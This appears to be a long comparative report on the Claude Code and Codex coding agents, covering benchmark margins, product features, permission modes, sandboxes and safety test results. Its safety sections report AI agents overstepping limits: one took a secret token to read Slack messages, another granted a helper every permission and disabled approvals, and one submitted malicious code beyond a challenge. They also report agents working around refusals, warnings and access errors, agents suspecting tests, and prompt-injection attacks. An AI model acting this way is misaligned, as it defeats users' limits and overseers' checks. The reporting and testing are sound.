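The index was then the average of DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the data company Scale AI's set of 124 questions about codebases. For each question, an agent must trace how a program works and explain it, and its answer passes only if it meets every item on a checklist. Astra scored 62% on those questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54%.

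Artificial Analysis revises the index often, and *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists the changes, which can reverse a ranking. Opus 5 led Astra by 68.1 to 67.0 under version 1.4, as OpenAI reported it, but trailed by 60 to 62 under version 1.5. The models were the same, but Artificial Analysis had replaced an older Terminal-Bench with the harder version 4.0, updated DeepSWE and changed how it graded the codebase questions. Astra's drop from 67 to 62 therefore doesn't mean that it had become worse.

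In October, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode 1.1. By 28 October, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code ranked first and Gemini 4 Carbon second (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so Astra in Codex was third at best. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which combines Anthropic and OpenAI models, came within two points of Opus 5.5 at half the cost per task. On the broader Intelligence Index, Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Astra 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but coding makes up only a quarter of that index.

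The grading could favour one side, because a model might prefer answers that resemble its own. In the current version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna grades the codebase questions and FrontierCode's checklists, while Claude Opus 5.5 reviews suspected cheating on FrontierCode. A Claude model graded the codebase questions in September, and Luna took over in October. If graders favour their own family, this change should have hurt Claude, but Anthropic moved from a shared first place to sole first place with its newer model.

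Artificial Analysis gives no credit to an agent that passes by editing the tests or copying a published solution. An attempt that ends in a safety refusal also scores zero, but if the agent switches to another model after a refusal, the attempt counts normally. Fable 5.1's entry allowed such switches, so a different model may have finished some of its tasks.

As on DeepSWE, the models differed more clearly in cost than in score. Astra cost $7.09 a task at maximum effort, about 40% less than Fable 5.1 and 30% less than Opus 5. These figures use the companies' per-token prices, but subscribers pay differently.

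None of these results shows how much Claude Code and Codex themselves contribute. Artificial Analysis describes a method for comparing harnesses by running the same two models, GPT-6 Luna and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, in each one at maximum effort, but lists the comparison as "coming soon". If it includes both Claude Code and Codex, it would cover the combinations of harness and model that other tests leave out, at least for two cheaper models.

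### Software engineering in GDPx

*GDPx*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and software engineering. Opus 5.5 scored 12.0% overall and Astra 9.6%. These totals are a poor guide to ordinary programming, such as fixing a billing service, because both models have safety filters that lower their scores by sometimes blocking work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

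*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon narrowly won the software-engineering tasks, ahead of both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6. If SemiAnalysis divided the tasks evenly among fields, each field would have about 19 tasks worth about five points each, so one or two tasks could decide a narrow win. Datacurve, which makes DeepSWE, supplied the software-engineering tasks, so they may share some of that benchmark's strengths and blind spots.

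The November update gives another reason to ignore the overall ranking when choosing a coding agent. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 16.4%, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) described Astra as bad at software engineering.

### Which gaps are larger than the margins

The table below compares the gaps between the best-placed Claude model and Astra with the margin of error on a single score. The margins are calculated by counting each task once, however many times an agent attempted it, so they allow for how a different set of tasks might have changed the result.

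| Test | Claude model | GPT-6 Astra | Gap | Margin on one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-SWE | Fable 5.1, 38.8% | 33.8% | 5.0 | about 30 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Opus 5, 73.7% | 74.1% | 0.4 | about 8 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Opus 5.5, 54.6% | 53.3% | 1.3 | about 10 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Opus 5.5, 45.5% | 42.8% | 2.7 | about 8 |
| Coding Agent Index 1.5 | Fable 5.1, 62 | 62 | 0 | about 6 |

These margins are cautiously wide, especially for Real-SWE, where the repeated attempts surely add some information. FrontierCode's partial credit also makes its true margins somewhat smaller. The gap between two models' scores has its own margin, which depends on how often they succeed and fail on the same tasks. This margin shrinks as the correlation between their results rises, and at a correlation of 0.5 it is about the same as the margin on one score.

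None of the five gaps exceeds its margin, and most are well below it. Even the largest, five points on Real-SWE, is less than half the lowest estimate of its margin, 11 points. Anthropic's 8.5-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is larger than repeated runs would normally produce, but smaller than the uncertainty of about 11 points that comes from testing only 66 tasks.

A small real lead for Opus 5.5 over Astra seems more likely than an exact tie. Opus 5.5 scored higher on both versions of FrontierCode, on Snorkel AI's and Vals AI's runs of Terminal-Bench, and on the October Coding Agent Index. If the models were equally good, Astra should have won some of these comparisons. The tests overlap, since the October index included both FrontierCode 1.1 and Terminal-Bench, so the five wins are weaker evidence than wins on five separate sets of tasks would be. For Fable 5.1 and Astra, the outside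 results don't clearly favor either model.

A test would need about 1,050 tasks, eight times as many as FrontierCode 2.0 has, to confirm a three-point lead. That is the size at which the margin of error on the gap falls to three points, if both models score near 45% and their results have a correlation of 0.5. Each FrontierCode task took 40 hours of work, so expert developers would need more than 40,000 hours to create that many.

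## How the two products work

The best Claude and GPT models have such similar scores that the programs around them may matter more to a buyer. By October 2026, Codex had counterparts to most of Claude Code's features. The remaining differences are easiest to see by following one job through both programs.

Suppose the online shop wants to offer express delivery for €9.90. Free shipping must not cover it, and the charge has to appear in the cart, on the invoice and in the confirmation email. A developer gives the job to an agent and asks for a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues can read and discuss before it is merged into the main code.

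### Where the agent runs

A developer can send a request to either product from a terminal program, a code editor extension, a desktop app, a website or a phone. In its guide to these options, Anthropic calls the terminal version of Claude Code the most complete for terminal work. The desktop app and editor extensions lack some of its features but make it easier to review changes. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent has the same loop and tools everywhere, so choosing the desktop app doesn't make it weaker.

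Which computer runs the code matters more. On the developer's own machine, the agent works with the current state of the project, including unfinished edits and the local test database. In the cloud, it usually works on a copy of the repository (the project's stored code and history), and someone may first have to install what the tests need. However, a cloud job continues after the developer closes the laptop.

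People often describe Claude Code as local and interactive, and Codex as remote and delegated. This description of Codex fits the cloud agent that OpenAI launched in May 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex*, explained that the user wrote a prompt and the agent worked in its own environment, then returned a diff (a list of the changed lines) after eight to ten minutes. Breuss (2025), in *Codex*, still called it a cloud-based agent that October, although he also mentioned a terminal app for local work.

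Both Codex and Claude Code can work on local files and run jobs in the cloud. Codex works locally from the terminal, the editor and the desktop app. Claude Code's "routines" can start a cloud job on a schedule or after an event on GitHub, the website where many teams keep their code. A colleague can also mention Claude under a bug report in Slack and get a pull request back.

The summary may even be backwards for jobs that have to move between the two places. Anthropic documents a command, `claude --teleport`, that pulls a job from the web or phone into the terminal, and another that passes a terminal session to the desktop app. In mid-November, Codex's terminal program could also connect to cloud conversations, but users still had to turn that connection on and it worked only on macOS and Linux, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's own notes.

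Some of the old difference remains. Anthropic offers scripting and its kit for building agents only through the terminal program, and OpenAI's *Codex manual* lists automatic code review and the Slack connection as cloud features of a ChatGPT plan. Developers may also have kept their old habits, which would explain why Imoh's advice still follows the old division. But a buyer who wants to work in a terminal or delegate work to the cloud can consider either product.

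The table lists the main features that both products have. Its sources are Anthropic's Claude Code changelog (2026) and weekly digest, *What's new* (2026), and OpenAI's documentation index, *Codex*.

| Feature | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Project instructions | CLAUDE.md, or AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md | AGENTS.md |
| Reusable instructions | Skills and plugins | Skills and plugins |
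| Memory between sessions | Auto-memory | Memories |
| Scheduled jobs | Routines | Automations |
| Parallel work on one project | Subagents, separate working copies | Subagents, separate working copies |
| User's own checks | Hooks | Hooks |
| Outside tools | Model Context Protocol | Model Context Protocol |
| Browser | Built into the desktop app, Chrome extension | Built into the desktop app, Chrome extension |
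| Control of other desktop programs | Yes | Yes |
| Review of pull requests on GitHub | Yes | Yes |

A feature that appears in both columns can still depend on the user's location or plan. For example, Codex's memories were off by default in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland when they became available there in June, according to a copy of OpenAI's changelog on kapook.pages.dev.

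### How the agent learns the project's rules

The shop's developers store prices in cents, never edit old invoices and run the tests with a particular command. An agent can't reliably guess these conventions, so both products read them from a text file at the start of a session.

Codex reads instructions from files called AGENTS.md, and a large project can have several. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex takes at most one instruction file from each folder, from the project's top folder down to the one where the developer started Codex. It joins the files in that order, so the more specific rules come last and override the general ones.

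If the invoice folder has its own AGENTS.md but the developer starts Codex in the top folder, Codex doesn't load the invoice rules at the start. Codex also stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 KiB, roughly 8,000 tokens of English. Because it starts with the top folder, a very long general file can use up the limit before Codex reaches the specific rules for the folder where the work takes place.

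Claude Code's own instruction file is CLAUDE.md. Until 18 September, teams that used both agents had to maintain two files or find a workaround. Claude Code now reads AGENTS.md in any project that has no CLAUDE.md. If a project contains both files, the agents can still end up with different rules, so the simplest solution is to keep only AGENTS.md. This also makes it easier to switch products or try the other one.

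Both products have skills, which hold instructions that only some jobs need. A skill might describe how the shop adds a new charge to its invoices, and the agent loads the details only when a job requires them. A plugin packages skills with other additions so that a team can share them. Anthropic's tools for checking whether such additions help are unusually good. One command shows how much context each skill uses, and another, added in September, runs Claude Code on a set of test cases with and without a plugin and compares the results.

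On 1 October, Anthropic began letting plugins change how Claude Code itself behaves. These "mods" can block an action, rewrite the instructions for a subagent or add panels to the screen. One built-in mod runs a second agent that watches the session and points out things the user or Claude may have missed. OpenAI's index describes Codex plugins more narrowly, as a way to add reusable workflows and app integrations.

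### Planning the change

For the express option, the developer would benefit from asking for a plan first. Both programs have a planning mode, in which the agent reads the code and proposes steps before editing anything. The plan might list the cart, the invoice code, the email template and four new tests. The developer may notice that the plan adds the €9.90 separately in the cart and on the invoice, the same kind of duplication that put the free-shipping bug in two places, and ask for one shared function instead. Making this request at the planning stage takes one sentence and avoids having to rewrite several files later.

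After approving a plan, a Codex user can choose to clear the context and start the work in a fresh session. This removes everything the agent read while planning, which is useful if it looked through 50 files and needs only five. But the new session then relies on the plan for information about the job. Since a fix on 13 November, Codex passes the full approved plan to the new session and keeps the old one open if the transfer fails. Users of earlier versions had reason to check that the whole plan had been transferred.

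Anthropic's distinctive addition is Ultraplan, which entered early preview in April. The developer starts it from the terminal, and Claude drafts a plan in the cloud. The developer can then comment on the plan in a web editor and run it in the cloud or locally. Ultraplan seems most useful for larger changes, when the developer wants to review a long plan point by point. A plan in the terminal is probably enough for the express option.

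### Subagents and parallel work

The agent now has to find every place where the shop calculates shipping. It can do this itself, but the search results would stay in its context for the rest of the job. A subagent can search in its own context window and return only a list of files.

In *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, Willison found OpenAI's subagents very similar to Anthropic's. Both products let users define specialised subagents with their own instructions and models, for example a cheap model for searching and a stronger one for checking security.

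Claude Code and Codex differ most clearly in who starts subagents. In its guide to subagents, which predates GPT-6, OpenAI says that Codex delegates when the user asks for it, or when the project's AGENTS.md or a skill requires it. Claude Code lets the model delegate a side task on its own. Claude Code users therefore give up some control over how the work is divided and how many tokens it uses, since every subagent reads and writes separately. Codex users have to remember to ask for delegation, but can add a standing instruction to AGENTS.md.

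Claude Code can also "fork" a conversation, which gives the subagent everything said so far. If a forked subagent writes the email template, its context already includes the fact that free shipping doesn't cover express delivery. An ordinary subagent gets this fact only if the main agent puts it in the instructions. Otherwise, the email may promise free express delivery on orders over €50. But a fork also includes everything in the session that is irrelevant to the subagent's task.

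Anthropic supports parallel work on a much larger scale. Since May, Claude has been able to write a script that coordinates dozens or hundreds of subagents, and since June those subagents have been able to start subagents of their own. This could help a company replace an outdated function in 2,000 files, but it would be wasteful for the express option, where most of the changes depend on the same shared function. OpenAI's guide recommends using parallel agents first for reading, testing and summarising, because several agents editing code at once can get in each other's way. This advice also applies to Claude Code.

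Developers who run several jobs at once need to know which ones are waiting for them. Since May, Claude Code has had a screen that shows which sessions are running, finished or blocked. Codex has a similar "agent command center". In November, OpenAI added markers for unread results and a search through older tasks to it.

### Hooks and outside tools

A model can overlook an instruction in AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. If the shop must never change old invoices, a hook protects them better. It runs the user's own command at a fixed point, such as before every shell command or after every edit. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* has an example hook that runs a Python script before each shell command and shows the user the message "Checking Bash command". A similar script could block any command that touches the folder of old invoices.

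OpenAI's index describes Codex's hooks as deterministic scripts, meaning that the same input always gives the same answer. Claude Code has such hooks too, but it also has hooks in which a model judges an action using a written instruction. These can check things that are hard to program, such as whether a change could expose customer data, but they are less predictable. On 8 October, Anthropic fixed a bug that had let through some actions that instructions beginning "Block commands that…" should have stopped.

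On the same day, Anthropic added a setting that lets Claude Code block an action if a hook's script crashes or takes too long. The action still goes ahead unless the user turns the setting on. That default is sensible for a hook that formats code, but a team using a hook to protect invoices should change it.

The request for express delivery may be in another system, such as an issue tracker. Both agents can read it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The developer connects the tracker once, and the agent can then look up the ticket and perhaps update it when the work is done.

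The model has to read a description of each connected tool, which uses up context. On 9 October, Anthropic doubled the default limit for descriptions sent at the start of a session to 4,096 characters. Twenty descriptions of that length would take up about 20,000 tokens before the job began. Claude Code can avoid most of this by searching for a tool's description when the model needs it. In Codex, a user can give a tool to a particular subagent. One example in OpenAI's guide is a subagent that only looks up documentation, through its own MCP connection.

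### Trying the result in a browser

The new tests pass, but they don't show whether a customer can find the express option. Either agent can open the shop in the browser built into its desktop app, put €60 of goods in the cart, choose express delivery and check that the charge is €9.90. The developer can watch and comment. If the page requires a login, the agent can use the developer's own Chrome browser through an extension. A later section covers the permission questions this raises.

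Both agents can also operate other desktop programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Claude Code can do this from the terminal or the desktop app, though the terminal version was released as a research preview. Since early September, Pro and Max subscribers on macOS have been able to keep working while Claude uses the computer in the background. Anthropic's desktop app can also run an iPhone app in a simulator and tap through it.

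OpenAI has concentrated on making computer use faster, and updated Codex together with GPT-6 Astra to do so. It reports that in simulations on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 40 minutes is still a long time, so computer use makes most sense when the agent has no quicker way to operate a program. For the shop, an automated browser test that the agent writes once and reruns in seconds would usually be better.

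### When the job outgrows the context window

The express option should fit into one context window. A larger job, such as replacing the shop's whole payment system, may not, and the September models have very different window sizes. Claude Code gives Opus 5.5 a window of one million tokens. In a guide to Codex, Crosley lists 272,000 for GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, and 500,000 for some later models, including GPT-6.1 Sol.

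The session from the earlier example, which opens with 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 at each step, would fill Astra's window of 272,000 tokens after 131 steps and Opus 5.5's window of one million after 495. The programs summarise the session somewhat before the window is full, but the ratio is about the same, so an Opus 5.5 session can run almost four times as long as an Astra session before that happens.

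The larger window costs more to use. Over those 495 steps, the model would read about 250 million tokens in total, including rereading. If the program cut the session back to 10,000 tokens whenever it reached 272,000, the total would be about 66 million. Prompt caching makes most of the rereading cheap, but not free. Le Recul found that GPT-6 Sol loses its price advantage over Opus 5.5 at 272,000 tokens, so OpenAI may have chosen that limit partly to control costs.

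A model can also work less reliably as a session fills up with old test logs and search results, even if there is plenty of room left. OpenAI's guide gives this as a reason to use subagents. Claude Code users can set compaction to start earlier, and since 2 October the program has saved that setting separately for each model. They can also summarise only the earlier part of a conversation and keep the recent part in full.

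Claude Code sometimes compacts a session before the context window is full. Anthropic caches the text of a session for an hour and charges less for cached text. If a developer leaves a session of more than 200,000 tokens idle in the terminal, Claude Code summarises it after about 54 minutes, just before the cache expires. The next message costs much less, but the agent may have lost some details. Anthropic introduced this on 14 October, and users can turn it off.

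OpenAI has tried to reduce Codex's dependence on summaries. In launch text quoted by 9to5Mac, OpenAI says each compaction can drop details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves. In Codex, Astra can instead keep notes from one context window to the next.

Suppose the agent first put the express charge into the function that calculates discounts, which broke the gift cards, and then moved it elsewhere. A summary may record where the charge is now but not why. Fifty steps later, the agent might tidy up the code and repeat the mistake. Repeated compaction makes this more likely, because each new summary is partly a summary of the last one. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving five is 59%. A note about the gift cards would stay unchanged, but it would help only if the agent wrote it and later looked it up.

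*Codex CLI v0.153.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experimental version of this. Codex shows the model how much room is left in its context window, so it can plan ahead, and adds notes on what happened earlier in the session. The model can also open a new context window without a summary if the current one has started to hinder it more than help. Vaughan warns developers not to build tools that read or edit the notes, because OpenAI hasn't documented their format and may change it.

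This approach is promising, but the benchmark results give little evidence of whether it works better than Claude Code's larger window. On DeepSWE, for example, any attempt that outgrows the context window fails automatically, so the benchmark tests neither method. OpenAI describes the notes as a feature of Astra, so the cheaper Sol may not have them. For very long jobs, the safest course in both products is to have the agent keep a written record in the project, where the developer can read and correct it.

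### Reviewing the work and opening the pull request

When the agent has finished, the developer reviews the diff. In VS Code, Claude Code has let users accept or reject each change separately since 17 September. The Codex app can also review the changes itself, and developers can select a finding to go to the relevant line.

If the result is bad, Claude Code's `/rewind` command can restore earlier versions of files, but not if the agent changed them through a shell command. The edited file looks the same either way, so the developer may not know which method the agent used. A better safeguard in either product is therefore to save the work in Git, the version-control system that most projects use, before the agent starts.

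Either agent can then write a description and open the pull request. Before that, a Claude Code user can run `/code-review`, which looks for bugs in the change, or `/ultrareview`, which sends the code to a group of agents in the cloud. Running `/ultrareview` is hard to justify for a small change to the checkout page but might be worthwhile for a new payment system.

Both products also review pull requests on GitHub, automatically or when someone asks in a comment. Since October, Anthropic has let administrators choose quick, standard or deep reviews for each repository. The shop could set its payment code to "deep" and its marketing pages to "quick". OpenAI has put more emphasis on a team's own rules. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) explains that reviews can apply rules from AGENTS.md, such as keeping customer data out of logs, and point the pull request's author to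 the guidance behind a finding. Claude Code's local review also checks conventions in CLAUDE.md, and a change on 5 October extended this to medium-effort reviews with Opus 5.5.

An automatic review does not count as approval, but until 20 October a repeat review by Anthropic's service could begin with "LGTM" ("looks good to me") even when serious findings from an earlier review were unresolved. A colleague who read only the first line could have merged a faulty change.

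The reviewer may also miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code. If Claude overlooked the confirmation email while writing the feature, another Claude model may overlook it during the review. Since both services work on GitHub, a team can have one company's agent write the code and the other's review it. Each team can easily test whether this catches enough extra bugs to justify a second subscription by trying it on a few old pull requests with known faults.

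### Open code and the choice of models

OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex's terminal program, so a company can inspect how it builds prompts or runs commands, and can change it. The release notes list individual changes and the engineers who made them. Claude Code launched as a proprietary program and apparently remains one. Anthropic publishes a detailed changelog on GitHub and takes bug reports there, but outsiders can't check how the program works from a changelog.

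This makes little difference to most individual developers. It matters more to a bank that has to audit the software on its computers, or to a researcher who wants to know why an agent failed. Even for them, Codex is only partly open, because the GPT-6 models are closed, and so is the format of the notes that Astra keeps.

The open code also helps show which model people were using. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. *GPT-6 Astra Arrives* (Vaughan, 2026) traced its arrival in the terminal program that day to a code change. The change let users configure Astra but didn't make it the default or list it in the model menu, so someone who tried "the new Codex" that week may well have tested an older model.

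On 22 September, the day Opus 5.5 came out, Anthropic also switched Claude Code's default model on its Pro and Team Standard plans from Sonnet to Opus. Subscribers who had kept the default setting got a stronger model, so their impressions from before and after that date aren't comparable.

The range of models in Codex also grew quickly. OpenAI (2026) says it released GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex on 29 September and describes the model as close to Astra on complex work at a lower cost. The French press reported a delay to GPT-6.1 the same day, so the delay presumably concerned another model in that family.

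Both programs can run other companies' models. In November, OpenAI added menus to Codex's terminal program that let users choose and set up other model providers. Claude Code can connect to a custom address instead of Anthropic's, and Specific Labs ran GLM 5.3 in it. Codex now makes this easier, which helps a company that wants to change models but keep the same agent.

However, a different model won't necessarily get the same harness. Since 27 October, on cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, Claude Code has sent a shorter set of built-in instructions to any model whose name it doesn't recognise. If another company's model does poorly in Claude Code, the shorter instructions could be part of the reason.

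## Permissions, isolation and safety

An agent that can run the shop's tests can also delete its files or send its payment keys to a stranger. By default, Codex guards against this by running commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files and network addresses they can reach. Claude Code's default is to have a second model decide whether to allow commands that might do harm.

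### What runs without asking

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands in the project folder without asking. It must ask before editing anything outside that folder or using the network. If the folder has no version control, Codex recommends a read-only mode. That guide dates from June, before GPT-6, but OpenAI still described the same default in September.

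Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code. Manual mode asks before most edits, commands and network requests. Since 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, in which a model called the classifier reviews actions instead. By late November, Anthropic had made auto mode the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. Scripted runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health data.

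| Who checks risky actions | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Manual | Ask for approval (default) |
| A second model | Auto (default) | Auto-review |
| Almost nobody | Bypass permissions | Full access |

The rows match only roughly. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval for ordinary work inside the project, while Codex's default mode mostly asks for approval to act outside it.

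Auto mode automatically allows reads and edits in the project folder, except edits to sensitive files such as Git's own records. The classifier checks most other actions. Its default rules allow Claude to push code to the project's main branch, which is risky for a shop whose website updates automatically after every push. Such a shop should add a rule that makes Claude Code ask first. Codex has to ask even without such a rule, because a push uses the network.

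Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands, but the user has to turn it on. It works on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (Linux inside Windows). Combining it with auto mode is probably the best choice in Claude Code for long unattended jobs on a developer's own machine, because auto mode uses a classifier to check what a command is for, and the sandbox limits the damage if the classifier is wrong.

### Is a model a better reviewer than a person?

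Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

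The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful at work. But even if they were three times as careful, they would catch only about 41%. Anthropic also found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many approve them out of habit. But auto mode still missed 116 of the dangerous commands. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

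The study didn't include Codex, where the sandbox makes many prompts unnecessary. Users who tire of the remaining prompts can turn on Auto-review, which has a model answer requests to cross the sandbox's boundary in their place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the boundary itself doesn't change. The reviewer OpenAI described was GPT-5.4 Thinking, an older model, at low reasoning effort. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the reviewer's refusals.

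### Deleting a directory

Suppose the agent has finished the express-delivery option and starts to tidy up. It decides the `old-invoices` folder is no longer needed and runs `rm -rf old-invoices`, which deletes the folder and everything in it without confirmation.

In Claude Code's auto mode, this command goes to the classifier. The default rules allow file operations in the project but block commands that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. Claude Code first checks Git for unsaved work and gives the classifier the result. The deletion will probably go ahead if Git can restore every file, but the classifier should block it if the folder contains work that exists nowhere else. Another mode, "accept edits", automatically approves `rm` commands inside the project, despite its name.

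Codex's sandbox allows the deletion because the folder is inside the project. According to OpenAI's guide, Codex prompts before leaving the project or using the network, so the developer may not get a prompt here. The sandbox makes the project's Git records read-only, so the developer could recover any invoices already saved in Git but would lose the rest.

If the agent tries to delete the user's whole home directory, Codex's sandbox blocks the deletion unless the user approves it. Claude Code relies on recognising the command. In September, it left the decision to the classifier, but newer versions ask the user in the terminal and block the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

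An accident is more likely to look like `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`, which should empty a temporary build folder. If the variable `BUILD_DIR` is blank, the shell tries to delete everything on the computer. Claude Code checks for this pattern, but Anthropic warns that the check can miss commands. It also covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, so it would not catch a Python script that did the same damage. In Codex's sandbox, the operating system blocks any program from deleting files outside the permitted folders, so the mistake doesn't have to be detected first.

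Claude Code's optional sandbox gives similar protection, although a sandboxed command can still delete the project. By default, Claude Code can retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and with some settings it does so without a permission prompt. A stricter setting turns these retries off.

Codex's Full access mode removes the sandbox and approvals, while Claude Code's bypass mode keeps a few checks, including one for commands it recognises as deleting the home directory. Anthropic recommends using bypass mode only in containers and virtual machines without internet access, where a mistake can't reach the user's own files.

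In the cloud, a bad deletion usually destroys only a copy of the project and any work not yet pushed. Codex's cloud containers have network access while they install the project's dependencies, and then the agent works offline unless the user allows internet access. OpenAI also removes stored passwords and keys before the agent starts. Claude Code's cloud sessions approve file edits automatically but don't offer bypass mode. But a container can't protect a live customer database if the agent has the database password and can connect to it.

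### Hidden instructions in web pages and files

To set up express delivery, the agent may have to read a courier's documentation. A prompt injection attack hides instructions in such text, such as a command to upload the shop's payment keys. The agent needs to treat the page as information and ignore any commands in it.

Codex runs commands offline by default, so even if the model is fooled, a command can't send the keys anywhere without approval. Its web search also reads stored copies of pages by default, which reduces exposure to newly planted attacks. Running offline does cause more interruptions, since the agent has to ask before it downloads a package.

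Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read web pages and install packages that the project already lists. To reduce the risk, Anthropic scans incoming text for signs of an attack, and a classifier blocks attempts to send sensitive data out. Claude Code omits the contents of files and web pages from what it sends the classifier, so an attacker can't hide instructions to the classifier in them.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products in July. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks ten times each, using the same browser tools for every model. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

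Most of the difference seems to come from the models. With the safeguards off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex's auto-review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, while Claude Code's auto mode had very few to stop.

Anthropic paid for the test, but the design doesn't obviously favour Claude. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at maximum effort while the Claude models ran at high effort. Even with no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate of attacks on Claude could be as high as 0.4% if the attempts were independent, or about 4% if each attack counts only once.

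The test is a poor guide to the September products. It covered neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6, and OpenAI updated Auto-review before Anthropic published the results. It also left out Codex's default mode and the protections in each company's browser extension.

### GPT-6 Astra's results

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol. Lower numbers are better in every row:

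| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection succeeds within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Agent tries to get past an Auto-review refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Agent works around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Harmful outcome in simulated office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated Codex tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The prompt-injection row comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. It used 1,810 attacks on coding, computer use and other tools. Astra's 8.5% isn't comparable with the 5.83% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the Trajectory Labs test, because the attacks were different and Gray Swan counted an attack as successful if any of 15 attempts worked. An attack with a 0.6% chance of working each time would have about an 8.6% chance of working at least once in 15 independent attempts.

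In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23%, an 18-fold reduction in failures. OpenAI also used the test's automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train its models, so the result may overstate their resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to Codex users. OpenAI had each model redo the final turn of 54,218 tasks that its staff had given Codex, with another model simulating the tools. A monitoring model then checked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 for Astra, about one in 1,600 tasks, and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, about one in 740.

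In one of Astra's 34 cases, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, while setting up an hourly helper to fix failing tests, it gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. Developers who let an agent set up scheduled jobs should check the permissions it chose.

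In 9.6% of the simulated tasks, Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That suspicion may make a model behave better than usual, but it probably doesn't explain the improvement, because Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded those tasks for both models.

The UK's AI Security Institute found a more serious weakness when it gave Astra very hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra exceeded the limits of the challenge in 60 of 499 attempts, for example by submitting malicious code to other people's projects. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in two of 500. Ordinary programming is very different, but the result is a good reason to state limits explicitly.

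In Claude Code, the classifier enforces limits stated in the conversation, such as "don't push", even if its usual rules would allow the action. It rereads these limits from the conversation each time, so compaction can erase them. A deny rule in the settings is safer for anything important.

OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions while customers use it in Codex, and can pause a conversation that looks dangerous. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so some damage may occur before it reacts. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models. The monitor is therefore useful only as a backup to the sandbox.

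All these results are for Astra. GPT-6 Sol is a different model, and OpenAI reports separate tests for it, so a buyer who chooses Sol for its price shouldn't assume it behaves as well.

### When safeguards block legitimate security work

A developer may ask the agent to attack a test copy of their online shop to find out whether a stranger could read customers' orders. A criminal might make almost the same request, so both companies restrict some security work. These restrictions can also affect honest developers.

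OpenAI offers verified defenders a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of a vulnerability with standard access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on a customer's own systems, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. Security teams with standard access would be testing a much less useful product, so they should arrange Daybreak Blue access before they choose Codex.

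Anthropic may hand the work to an older Claude model, as it did in its benchmark runs. This is more convenient than a refusal, but a developer who doesn't notice the switch may blame Opus 5.5 for a weaker answer.

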